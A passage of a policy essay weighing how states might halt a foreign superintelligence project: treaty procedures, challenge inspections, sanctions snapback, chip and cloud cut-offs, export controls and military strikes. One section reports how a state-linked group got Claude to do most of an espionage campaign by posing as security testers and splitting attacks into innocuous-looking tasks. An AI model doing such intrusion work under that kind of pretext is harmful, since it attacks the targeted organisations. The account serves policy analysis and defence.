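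Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, finds a similar gap in the law as a whole. The rules on force cover how wars start and how armies fight them, but neglect states' peacetime military preparations. Lubin focuses mainly on design choices in AI and cyber weapons. The gap is even more serious for superintelligence, because outsiders may be able to intervene only during the preparations.

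After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments tried to loosen the test with terms such as "anticipatory self-defence" and "elongated imminence", which HCSS's *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025) describes as attempts to reshape the law. On the loosest reading, a state may strike at its last real opportunity to prevent an attack, even if the attack is far off. This reading suits AI much better, but almost any government falling behind a rival could invoke it.

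Lawyers are still arguing about how far the right of self-defence extends. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *London Conference On International Law 2026* (2026) reports that a panel at the London conference, held on 1 and 2 October 2026, debated the risks of extending it to perceived future threats and discussed how much depends on the facts behind each claim. An intervener in an AI crisis might have very few facts. In the earlier example, even two independent alarms left a 23% chance that the suspected site was innocent.

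### Countermeasures and other steps short of force

A government needs no special authority for acts that are merely unfriendly. It can refuse to sell chips, deny visas or order its companies to close a foreign state's accounts, unless it has agreed by treaty not to.

Countermeasures are acts that would normally break international law, such as suspending a trade or aviation agreement, but are lawful as a response to another state's breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. Countermeasures must aim to make the other state comply, must be proportionate to the injury and can't involve force. The injured state normally has to demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. Cyber sabotage that destroys equipment may count as force, which would rule it out as a countermeasure.

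A state that uses AI to disable another country's hospitals clearly breaks international law, and the victim can respond with countermeasures if it can establish who was responsible. But no general rule forbids a state from training a powerful model. The duty of due diligence, which requires a state not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to harm other countries, might help in some cases. A government that ignored warnings about a runaway system might violate that duty, but probably not before the danger was plain. The law is also unsettled on whether states that have suffered no injury can take countermeasures on behalf of everyone.

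A plea of necessity excuses a state for breaking an obligation when this is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", even if the target has done nothing wrong. In a 1997 case about dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that even a distant peril could be imminent if it was certain and inevitable. Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view of superintelligence could argue that the danger meets this standard, but a 10% chance of extinction would not. Necessity also can't excuse a violation of the Charter's ban on aggression, so at most it could justify economic or similar measures.

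### Consent given in advance

States could avoid many of these difficulties by agreeing in a treaty on what is forbidden and what others may do about it, but the main drawback is the time this takes. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. Two years after it opened for signature, only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* ("Signing is easy, complying is harder", 2026).

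The convention deals with human rights and democracy and gives nobody the power to halt a project. It also lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. A state could use that exemption for almost any project that would worry a foreign government. Countries have been slow to ratify the convention even though it requires relatively little of them, so a treaty that allowed foreign inspections and strikes could take much longer.

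Fear can speed up agreement, however. Negotiations on a test ban had gone on for years, but the 1963 treaty took effect less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis and 66 days after its signing.

States have also agreed in advance to the use of force. The African Union's founding treaty lets the union intervene in a member state to stop war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. In December 2015 its security body proposed sending 5,000 troops to Burundi, but Burundi objected, and the next month the member states' leaders declined to send them. Consent in a treaty makes intervention lawful, but governments must still be willing to act.

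### The procedure in the MIRI draft

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI is a detailed attempt to settle in advance who may act. MIRI's *Summary* describes an Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, that decides by unanimous consensus. A party that suspects a breach would proceed as follows:

1. It notifies the suspected state, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
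2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, it can ask the Executive Council for a challenge inspection.
3. If the Council agrees, the suspected state must admit inspectors within 24 hours.
4. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

Inspectors therefore could not be sure of access before the sixth day, even if the Council decided at once. Six days is 4% of the 145-day training run but 41% of the 14.5-day one. Scher and colleagues chose five days for the explanation because the ten days allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention seemed too slow for AI, and they think even five may be too many.

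Article XII lets a single party take Protective Actions, including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes, without waiting for the Council. The party needs credible evidence, and its action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the party must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It has to explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it can't use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions. The Council reviews each action afterwards and can impose penalties for unjustified ones.

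The draft bases all this on self-defence under Article 51, but does not require an imminent attack. A party may act if a state is already carrying out activities aimed at building superintelligence, or "imminently intends" to. In the usual legal terms, much of this force would be preventive, although the draft calls it pre-emptive.

Parties could consent to such a rule among themselves, within the limits of the Charter. But Article XII also covers states that never joined, and a treaty can't take away the rights of a state that hasn't accepted it. An intervener would have to justify action against those states under the ordinary law of self-defence.

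A state that wants to leave the treaty must give 12 months' notice under Article XV. During that time it must give up or disable all its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other states could still take Protective Actions against it after it left. These terms are much stricter than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires 90 days' notice. Finke's four-month notice period is meant to make leaving easier.

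North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, shows how little a notice period can achieve on its own. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had served nearly all of its notice in 1993, before suspending an earlier attempt to withdraw. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not end its programme.

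### When the accused state is the United States or China

Suppose American satellites find what looks like a secret data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents in western China. The United States sends a notice under the MIRI draft, and five days later China replies that the site serves only ordinary customers. The United States asks for a challenge inspection, but both members of the Executive Council must agree to it, and China refuses. The United States then turns to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto.

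The treaty's collective procedure would end there, after about a week. The United States could still impose sanctions or take Protective Actions on its own authority. If it bombed the site, the Executive Council would have to review the strike, but the United States could block any finding that it was unjustified. The same would happen with the roles reversed, so the draft's rules could restrain every country except the two most likely to build superintelligence.

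*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let a majority of a 15-member council order an inspection. The council includes the five permanent members of the Security Council, but China couldn't block an inspection if eight other members supported it. A majority would also decide the review of a strike, so the United States couldn't clear its own strike alone.

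Majority voting is much better for enforcement, but it makes the treaty harder to accept for the two countries it most needs. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council, arguing that it reflects geopolitical reality and can change the rules quickly. A compromise would keep unanimity for changes to the treaty but exclude an accused member from votes on its own case.

The superpowers might still refuse to comply. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to turn away inspectors on national security grounds, whatever the treaty requires. A majority vote would at least establish that a refusal was a breach, which would give other states a legal basis for countermeasures.

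### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The MIRI draft models its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it lets a single council member block an inspection by objecting. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in that decision, and the high threshold means a few friendly governments can't protect a suspect.

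The host must take the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country and let them inside within 108. They can then stay for 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees, so the process can take eight days. The 108 hours before entry are long enough to remove chemicals or erase a computer's records. Emptying a large data centre of chips would be harder, especially with observers at the exits.

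The convention has been in force since 1997 and had 193 member states in December 2025, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Yet no state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, despite serious concerns about whether Syria and Russia were complying. A state that requests one may have to reveal intelligence sources, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared.

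On 7 April 2018 a chemical attack struck the Syrian town of Douma. The United States, Britain and France responded with airstrikes a week later. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions their choice of one of the targets. An inspection might have shown whether that site was worth bombing. The three governments chose to strike even though the legal procedure for an inspection was nearly as fast as the military one.

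An AI treaty could make inspections more routine, for example by requiring a minimum number each year. A request would then seem less like an accusation, and governments would be less reluctant to make one in a crisis.

### The return of sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran got around the veto in another way. The Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran but agreed that any participant in the deal could report a serious breach. Under this "snapback" mechanism, the sanctions would return 30 days after a report unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted, and no member could veto their return.

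Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure on 28 August 2025. A resolution to continue the relief failed on 19 September, with four votes in favour and nine against. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on schedule on the night of 27 September.

The legal process took only 30 days, but Iran had first exceeded the deal's limits on enriched uranium in July 2019. Governments spent six years on diplomacy before they used snapback successfully, and by then Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The United States had tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but most Council members held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal. No member could veto the 2025 decision, but Iran, Russia and China rejected the outcome as invalid.

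Parties to an AI agreement could similarly approve a set of sanctions at the start and suspend them while everyone complied. A 30-day wait would be too long because the training run takes only 14.5 days, but a three-day wait might be short enough if the evidence and the sanctions list were ready.

The major powers would be much harder to persuade to accept such a rule for themselves. The permanent members of the Security Council agreed to snapback in 2015, when the target was Iran. For AI, the United States and China would each have to let a rival restore sanctions against it. They might agree if each worried more about the other cheating than about losing its own freedom to cheat.

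### Selective enforcement and the risk of abuse

If the United States and China controlled the system, other countries would have to follow rules that those two could break. Smaller states might accept this if they feared superintelligence enough, much as most countries have accepted the unequal division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. But they would be giving up control of a technology with enormous economic value, and would have no vote on whether the danger had passed.

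At the UN in September 2026, Clément Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, called the unequal distribution of powerful AI the "biggest risk", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He favours open-source models as a remedy. His company has an interest in this view because it hosts such models, but many governments without a frontier laboratory are likely to share it. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the same meeting that no person, company or country should use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on others, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. An enforcer could impose its worldview in this way if it shut down everyone else's advanced AI and kept its own.

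Powers to intervene can outlast their original purpose. The Security Council authorised force in 1990 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, without setting an end date. In 2003 the United States and Britain relied partly on that authorisation to invade Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that it turned out not to have. An AI treaty could reduce this danger if each authorisation named the site, the permitted measures and an expiry date. Some emergency powers in the MIRI draft already have time limits. For example, the head of its technical body can tighten the training limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

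Critics also worry that officials who can track researchers, inspect training runs and shut down data centres could use these powers at home against political opponents or commercial rivals. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their agreement in this way. They recommend narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards, and point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of nuclear research.

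They reply mainly that the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from making their rule permanent. A halt would give societies time to build better institutions first.

This is a strong argument against leaving superintelligence to a few executives, but a weaker defence of this system. It depends on someone building a superintelligence that does what its owners want, which the drafters consider unlikely with current methods. If they are right, the halt prevents extinction rather than tyranny, and people may reasonably accept some risk of abuse in exchange. For those who think superintelligence is distant or impossible, the system would bring surveillance without the benefit. Independent courts and regular public votes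 on renewing the powers would help limit abuse in democracies, but China's government faces neither, and it would hold half the votes on the Executive Council.

### Where diplomacy stands in October 2026

The Security Council first met on the risks of AI in 2023, and Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired another meeting in 2024, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* summarises the Council's open debate in September 2025, where speakers warned that the misuse of AI could pose an existential threat.

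On 23 September 2026 the Council heard from Altman, Delangue, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent" and said no member could contain them alone. He also called for licensing of frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Licensing could help a government stop a company on its own territory, but it would give other countries no power over a state that licensed its own dangerous project.

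The members disagreed about what to do. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the Council to share best practices rather than establish a global regulatory scheme, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted closer cooperation, including on emergency response. China sounds more open to international rules, but its general support for cooperation does not mean it would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

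Direct talks between the United States and China have moved further. Their officials resumed discussions on AI in May 2026, although *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) says that neither side is prepared to slow down. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel would help the two sides exchange information but would not authorise either to act.

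Amodei suggested that the Council begin with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. This may be the most realistic proposal from the meeting, but that particular ban would change the law less than it seems to, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means. A narrow ban on training AI systems beyond human control would fill a gap in the law. Starting such a project would then break an agreement, so other states could respond with countermeasures before anyone had been harmed.

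## Cutting off chips, AI services and money

A government can usually refuse to supply a foreign state without breaking international law, so it may need only hours to authorise cutting off AI services, chips or banking. But these measures work only on things the state gets from abroad.

| Measure | Who can order it | How soon it takes effect | What the state keeps | Common ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
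| Closing accounts | The AI company | Minutes per account; days for a whole campaign | Models on its own chips | New accounts, other models |
| Barring access to a model | The AI company's home government | Hours | Models on its own chips and from other suppliers | Front companies, open-weight models |
| Suspending cloud services | The cloud company, or a government with power over it | Minutes to months | Chips on its own territory | Moving the work elsewhere |
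| Disabling chips remotely | Nobody at present | Days or weeks, if future chips needed licences | Chips without the mechanism | Hacking the mechanism, buying other chips |
| Export controls | Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines | Months to years | Every chip already delivered | Smuggling, renting, domestic production |
| Financial sanctions | One government, a coalition or the Security Council | Hours for frozen assets; usually years for a change of policy | Anything it can pay for at home | Other currencies, third countries, theft |

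### Closing the accounts of a spying campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using its Claude model to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labelled GTG-1002 (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025).

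The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, and people stepped in mainly to approve important steps. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness, exploit it and explore the network behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on the attack. Extracting and sorting a victim's data took another two to six hours.

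Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, the company investigated the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and alerted victims and the authorities. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

No government had to authorise the bans, and the case is good evidence that a company can act against a state's misuse of AI within days. But ten days is slow compared with an attack that takes hours. The bans also didn't remove the intruders from networks they had already entered, and Anthropic found signs that they had passed their access to those networks to other teams. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, so it couldn't tell whether the group carried on with another model. Most of the group's hacking tools were standard open-source programs, which another model could operate.

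Anthropic published little evidence that would let outsiders check the attribution to China. A company can ban hackers without knowing who employs them, but a government would need much more evidence before punishing a state. The bans also don't seem to have discouraged others. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 labelled groups under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, though some may not work for governments.

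### The June 2026 access ban

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) adds that the company shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the restriction in a letter dated 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

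One letter closed two of the world's most capable models to everyone within about a day. The government could do this because Anthropic was under its jurisdiction and controlled all access to the models. The government also skipped any public process, and it had not released the text of the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined the legal basis.

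The ban did not test whether a hostile state can be stopped, however, because it singled out no country and so nobody had to attribute an attack or prove a breach. Adversaries, allies and Americans all lost access. A provider may not know its users' nationalities, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationalities.

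A ban this broad is hard to sustain because it hurts the country that imposes it. This one would have had to last eight times as long to cover the 145-day training run in the earlier example. There is also no public evidence that it forced any government to abandon an operation. A state that relied on the two models could have switched to a competitor's, or tried to regain access through front companies or fraudulent accounts once the models were available to Americans again.

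### Why open-weight models weaken a cut-off

A state that loses its accounts with AI companies can switch to an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, so the best open-weight models in May 2026 roughly matched the closed models of January. Those closed models were newer than anything GTG-1002 could have used in September 2025. A similar group could probably now run such a campaign on its own chips, and AI companies couldn't stop it by closing accounts.

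The four-month figure is an average across benchmarks and excludes unreleased models. A model that does well on benchmarks may still do worse in a long intrusion. But a second-best model may be good enough to cause harm, and a state's own hardware may limit it more than its choice of model does.

Cutting off access could achieve more if it began long before a crisis. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese progress depends heavily on the outputs of American models. If that is right, blocking mass copying of those outputs for several years could slow the next generation of open-weight models. Blocking access once a crisis has begun may set the state back by only about four months.

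### Suspending rented computing power

A cloud company can disconnect a customer in minutes, but deciding to do so may take much longer, and a customer that expects to be cut off can leave in the meantime. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services used by an Israeli military intelligence unit, about seven weeks after the Guardian reported that the unit stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. According to the Guardian, the unit moved the data out within days of that report.

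Renting chips has been especially important for China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that American rules stopped companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced chips but appeared to let them rent the same chips elsewhere. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in summer 2026 that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

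On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule against this practice. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to provide a Chinese company with more than a set amount of computing power from controlled chips. The rule can cover chips that are already installed, which makes it more useful in a crisis than a ban on new sales. But it works only outside the target's territory, where the operator has a reason to comply with US rules.

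The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. With 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, that many chips would pass the MIRI draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. The rule's limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, so a customer could also rent less than the limit from each of several unconnected ones. Operators that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, enough time to finish the 14.5-day training run six times. The rule sensibly tightens controls in peacetime, but stopping a breakout would require an order that takes effect immediately.

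### Disabling chips remotely

If manufacturers could switch off advanced chips remotely, a government might halt a data centre without entering the country. No such system is known to exist for today's AI chips. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denies that its products have a kill switch and argues that they never should.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exporters of advanced chips to use a location-tracking or inventory system to prevent diversion to countries such as China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

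TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes a method Nvidia has developed to estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to exchange messages with the company's servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its message, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer unless someone copies the secret key that identifies the chip.

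Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, think the best system would combine these checks with a small number of physical inspections. Few chips are covered at present. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia's tracking tool is on more than 100,000 processors, which is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the tool.

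Locating a smuggled chip does not stop it from working. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who supports the act, therefore plans a stricter bill for 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The bill would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting. The regulator could then halt a data centre by refusing to renew the licences.

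The speed of the halt would then depend on how long each licence lasted. A state with 30-day licences could keep its chips running for up to 30 days after a refusal, long enough to complete the 14.5-day run twice. One-day licences would allow a much faster halt, but a fault in the licensing system could shut down compliant data centres around the world within a day. The scheme would also not affect existing chips unless manufacturers could add the lock to them and persuade hostile owners to install it.

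Chip makers' main objection is that criminals or foreign spies could use the same mechanism. Nvidia points to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that even a location system could let attackers disable chips in American military systems and critical infrastructure. The objection is strong against a secret switch in every processor but weaker against a disclosed licensing system used only in large AI data centres, although that system would still be an attractive target.

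The industry's claim that tracking may not be feasible is harder to accept. In March 2026, a trade association that includes Nvidia called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, and Nvidia later announced that it would require similar tracking from some customers.

Buyers also have reasons to object to chips that foreigners can disable. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which the company denies having. A government that expects foreigners to switch off its data centres in a crisis will try to buy chips elsewhere, so this threat could speed up the move to Chinese chips.

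### Why export controls leave the existing stock

Export controls stop future deliveries, but the chips a state already owns keep working. Suppose a state has 100,000 H100-equivalents and would otherwise double its stock every six months. A complete embargo begins today, and 9% of the state's chips fail each year and are not replaced. The state wants a capability that now takes 145 days of training, and better algorithms cut the compute required by a factor of three each year.

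| Years from now | Chips without an embargo | Training time without an embargo | Chips under a complete embargo | Training time under a complete embargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 145 days | 100,000 | 145 days |
| 1 | 400,000 | 12 days | 91,000 | 53 days |
| 2 | 1,600,000 | 1 day | 83,000 | 19 days |

The embargo adds nothing to the 145 days if the state starts training immediately, but it does keep the state much weaker. After two years, the state would have about a twentieth of the chips it could otherwise have had, which would limit how many copies of a model it could run and how large a future model it could train. But the state would still reach the original capability faster each year, so even a perfect embargo could only delay it from reaching a fixed level, not prevent it.

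Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls also push companies to do more with less, through better use of memory and computer-generated training data. Chinese developers would have wanted these savings anyway, since chips are expensive, so it is hard to say how many of them the controls caused. But an embargo can't block better algorithms, and the calculation above shows how quickly they can offset the loss of chips.

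Controls on chipmaking equipment act even more slowly, but they can affect machines already in use, because factories need parts and maintenance for their lithography machines. The Match Act, another measure attached to the American defence bill, originally banned companies such as ASML from servicing certain machines in China. Eastland reports that the softened version would require them to get American permission instead.

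### How many chips get through

The controls have been incomplete and have changed over time. The United States first imposed sweeping restrictions on chips for China in October 2022. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain less advanced chips and began reviewing applications case by case. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Some of these may not have been delivered, and Nvidia has since said that it stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it could ship to China. If all the approved chips had arrived, there would have been about nine times as many as the 100,000 in the example.

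Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. That was roughly 10% of the country's capacity for training AI and 6% of its capacity for inference, though higher estimates put these shares at 40% and 30%. If smugglers brought 140,000 H100-equivalents a year to the state in the example, its stock would more than double in the first year despite the embargo. Training would then take about three weeks instead of 53 days.

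American prosecutors accused three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, of a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, the accused sold the servers to a company in Bangkok that was supposedly building data centres in Thailand, and used a hair dryer to move stickers from genuine machines to dummy ones to deceive inspectors. C4ADS (2026), a research group that tracks illicit trade, reported that restricted Nvidia chips still reached China through Southeast Asia and through purchases by universities.

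Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that proven diversion was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the capacity China already has. The company has an interest in making the problem look small, and proven cases exclude undetected smuggling. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

Enforcement can also take years. American authorities investigated the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed for more than two years over suspected diversion of chips to China. Nvidia cut off sales to it in June 2025, but the government did not put it on a trade blacklist until November 2026. An intervening government would have to stop shipments on suspicion, because a criminal investigation could easily outlast the time available to respond.

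Making its own chips would let China grow its stock without smuggling. The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its next AI chip in the first quarter of 2027, nine months earlier than planned, and that DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei chips. An analyst quoted in the article says Chinese developers still used advanced Nvidia chips for training. The controls may therefore slow China considerably for several years, but they are becoming less effective. They would work much better against a state with no chip industry and no friendly supplier.

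### Financial sanctions

Governments can also freeze a state's foreign assets and cut its banks off from international payments. The US president can order this under a 1977 emergency powers law, while the EU generally needs the agreement of all 27 member governments. A state under sanctions will find it harder to buy chips or rent data centres abroad, but can still pay its own engineers and power companies in its own currency.

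Sanctions can damage a country's economy quickly without changing what its government does, as happened with Russia. On 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion of Ukraine, Western governments announced that they would block the Russian central bank from using the reserves it held abroad. On the next trading day the rouble fell by more than a quarter at one point, and the central bank raised its main interest rate from 9.5% to 20%. By April the rouble had recovered, and Russia kept fighting for years.

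*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer and three colleagues, is the best-known attempt to measure how often sanctions succeed. Its 2007 edition covers 204 cases and counts 34% as at least partial successes. The rate was 51% when governments wanted a modest change of policy, 31% when they wanted to weaken a country's military potential, and 21% when they wanted to stop a military adventure. A demand to give up advanced AI would probably be closer to the last two.

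Even the 34% figure may be too high. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five, or about 4% of all cases. He concluded that in many of the others, force had settled the dispute or the target had never really conceded. The two figures differ partly because Hufbauer's team also gave sanctions credit when they helped other measures to work. Pape's finding is a serious warning for an intervener that plans to use sanctions alone.

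Successful sanctions also take a long time. In an earlier edition, Hufbauer and two co-authors found that successful sanctions lasted about three years on average and failed ones about eight. Successes are shorter partly because governments usually lift sanctions once they get what they want. But even three years is three times Gan's 12-month response window and more than seven times the 145-day training run. A snapback procedure could bring sanctions into force sooner, but the target could still take just as long to give in.

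The Suez crisis of 1956 was an exception. When Britain invaded Egypt, the United States withheld financial support while Britain was losing its dollar and gold reserves. Britain agreed to a ceasefire on 6 November, a day after its paratroopers landed, and completed its withdrawal by late December. Britain was also under heavy diplomatic pressure, but the case suggests that financial pressure can work within days against an ally that urgently needs help.

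States that are already isolated have less to lose and may find other ways to raise money. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. A state with advanced AI might get better at this kind of theft.

The threat of sanctions may be more effective than imposing them. In a 2014 study of nuclear proliferation, the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that the low success rate of imposed sanctions is misleading, because states that depend on the United States avoid starting weapons programmes that would bring sanctions, and those that go ahead tend to have little to lose. South Korea, for example, cancelled the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium in January 1976 under American pressure. Governments could likewise announce in advance the sanctions they would impose for an AI breakout. That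 might deter a state that depends on foreign chips and finance, but a state that started a breakout anyway would probably have prepared for the sanctions.

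## What sabotage and military strikes stop, and for how long

Sanctions and supply cut-offs leave a state with the chips, models and power stations it already has. To disable those, an intervener must act on the state's own territory, through covert sabotage, cyberattack or military force. No government is known to have attacked a foreign AI programme to halt it. The closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes and from Iran's strikes on commercial data centres in March 2026.

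### What the CNAS report proposes

*Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026, is the most discussed policy paper on these options. Its author, Jacob Stokes, was a national security official in the Obama administration. Its recommendations include the exercise on when and how to intervene, diplomatic channels with China, better tracking of what goes into AGI, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China builds it first. The paper does not recommend attacking China.

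Stealing China's system would give the United States the same capability but would not stop China from using it. That might satisfy a US government that fears domination. But if the danger is that nobody can control the system, a second copy makes things worse.

The report also discusses harsher measures. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes a passage in which a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes suggests there that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the passage on missiles and bombs, which Stokes presents as the final option and "the most dangerous".

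Press accounts made this sound more like a plan than it was. Wilkins sums up the idea as "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". Wilkins writes that the lagging state "could" attempt sabotage, while TechRadar writes that the United States "should". The CNAS report assumes AGI for the sake of analysis and makes no judgement about whether it will arrive, but both articles claim that it treats AGI as inevitable. In China's state-run press, Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism".

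Stokes does take the option seriously. At an online event in early September, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. They would also need to estimate how much time a strike would gain, and the nuclear record can help with that.

### Four attacks on nuclear programmes

| Attack | Aim | Damage | Estimated delay | What the programme did next |
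|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, June 1981 | Deny Iraq plutonium | Destroyed the reactor before it started up | Disputed; Iraq was close to a bomb ten years later | Continued in secret by another method |
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Slow uranium enrichment | About 1,000 centrifuges | Between almost nothing and two years | Expanded |
| Al-Kibar, Syria, September 2007 | Deny Syria plutonium | Destroyed an almost finished reactor | Open-ended | Never rebuilt, as far as is known |
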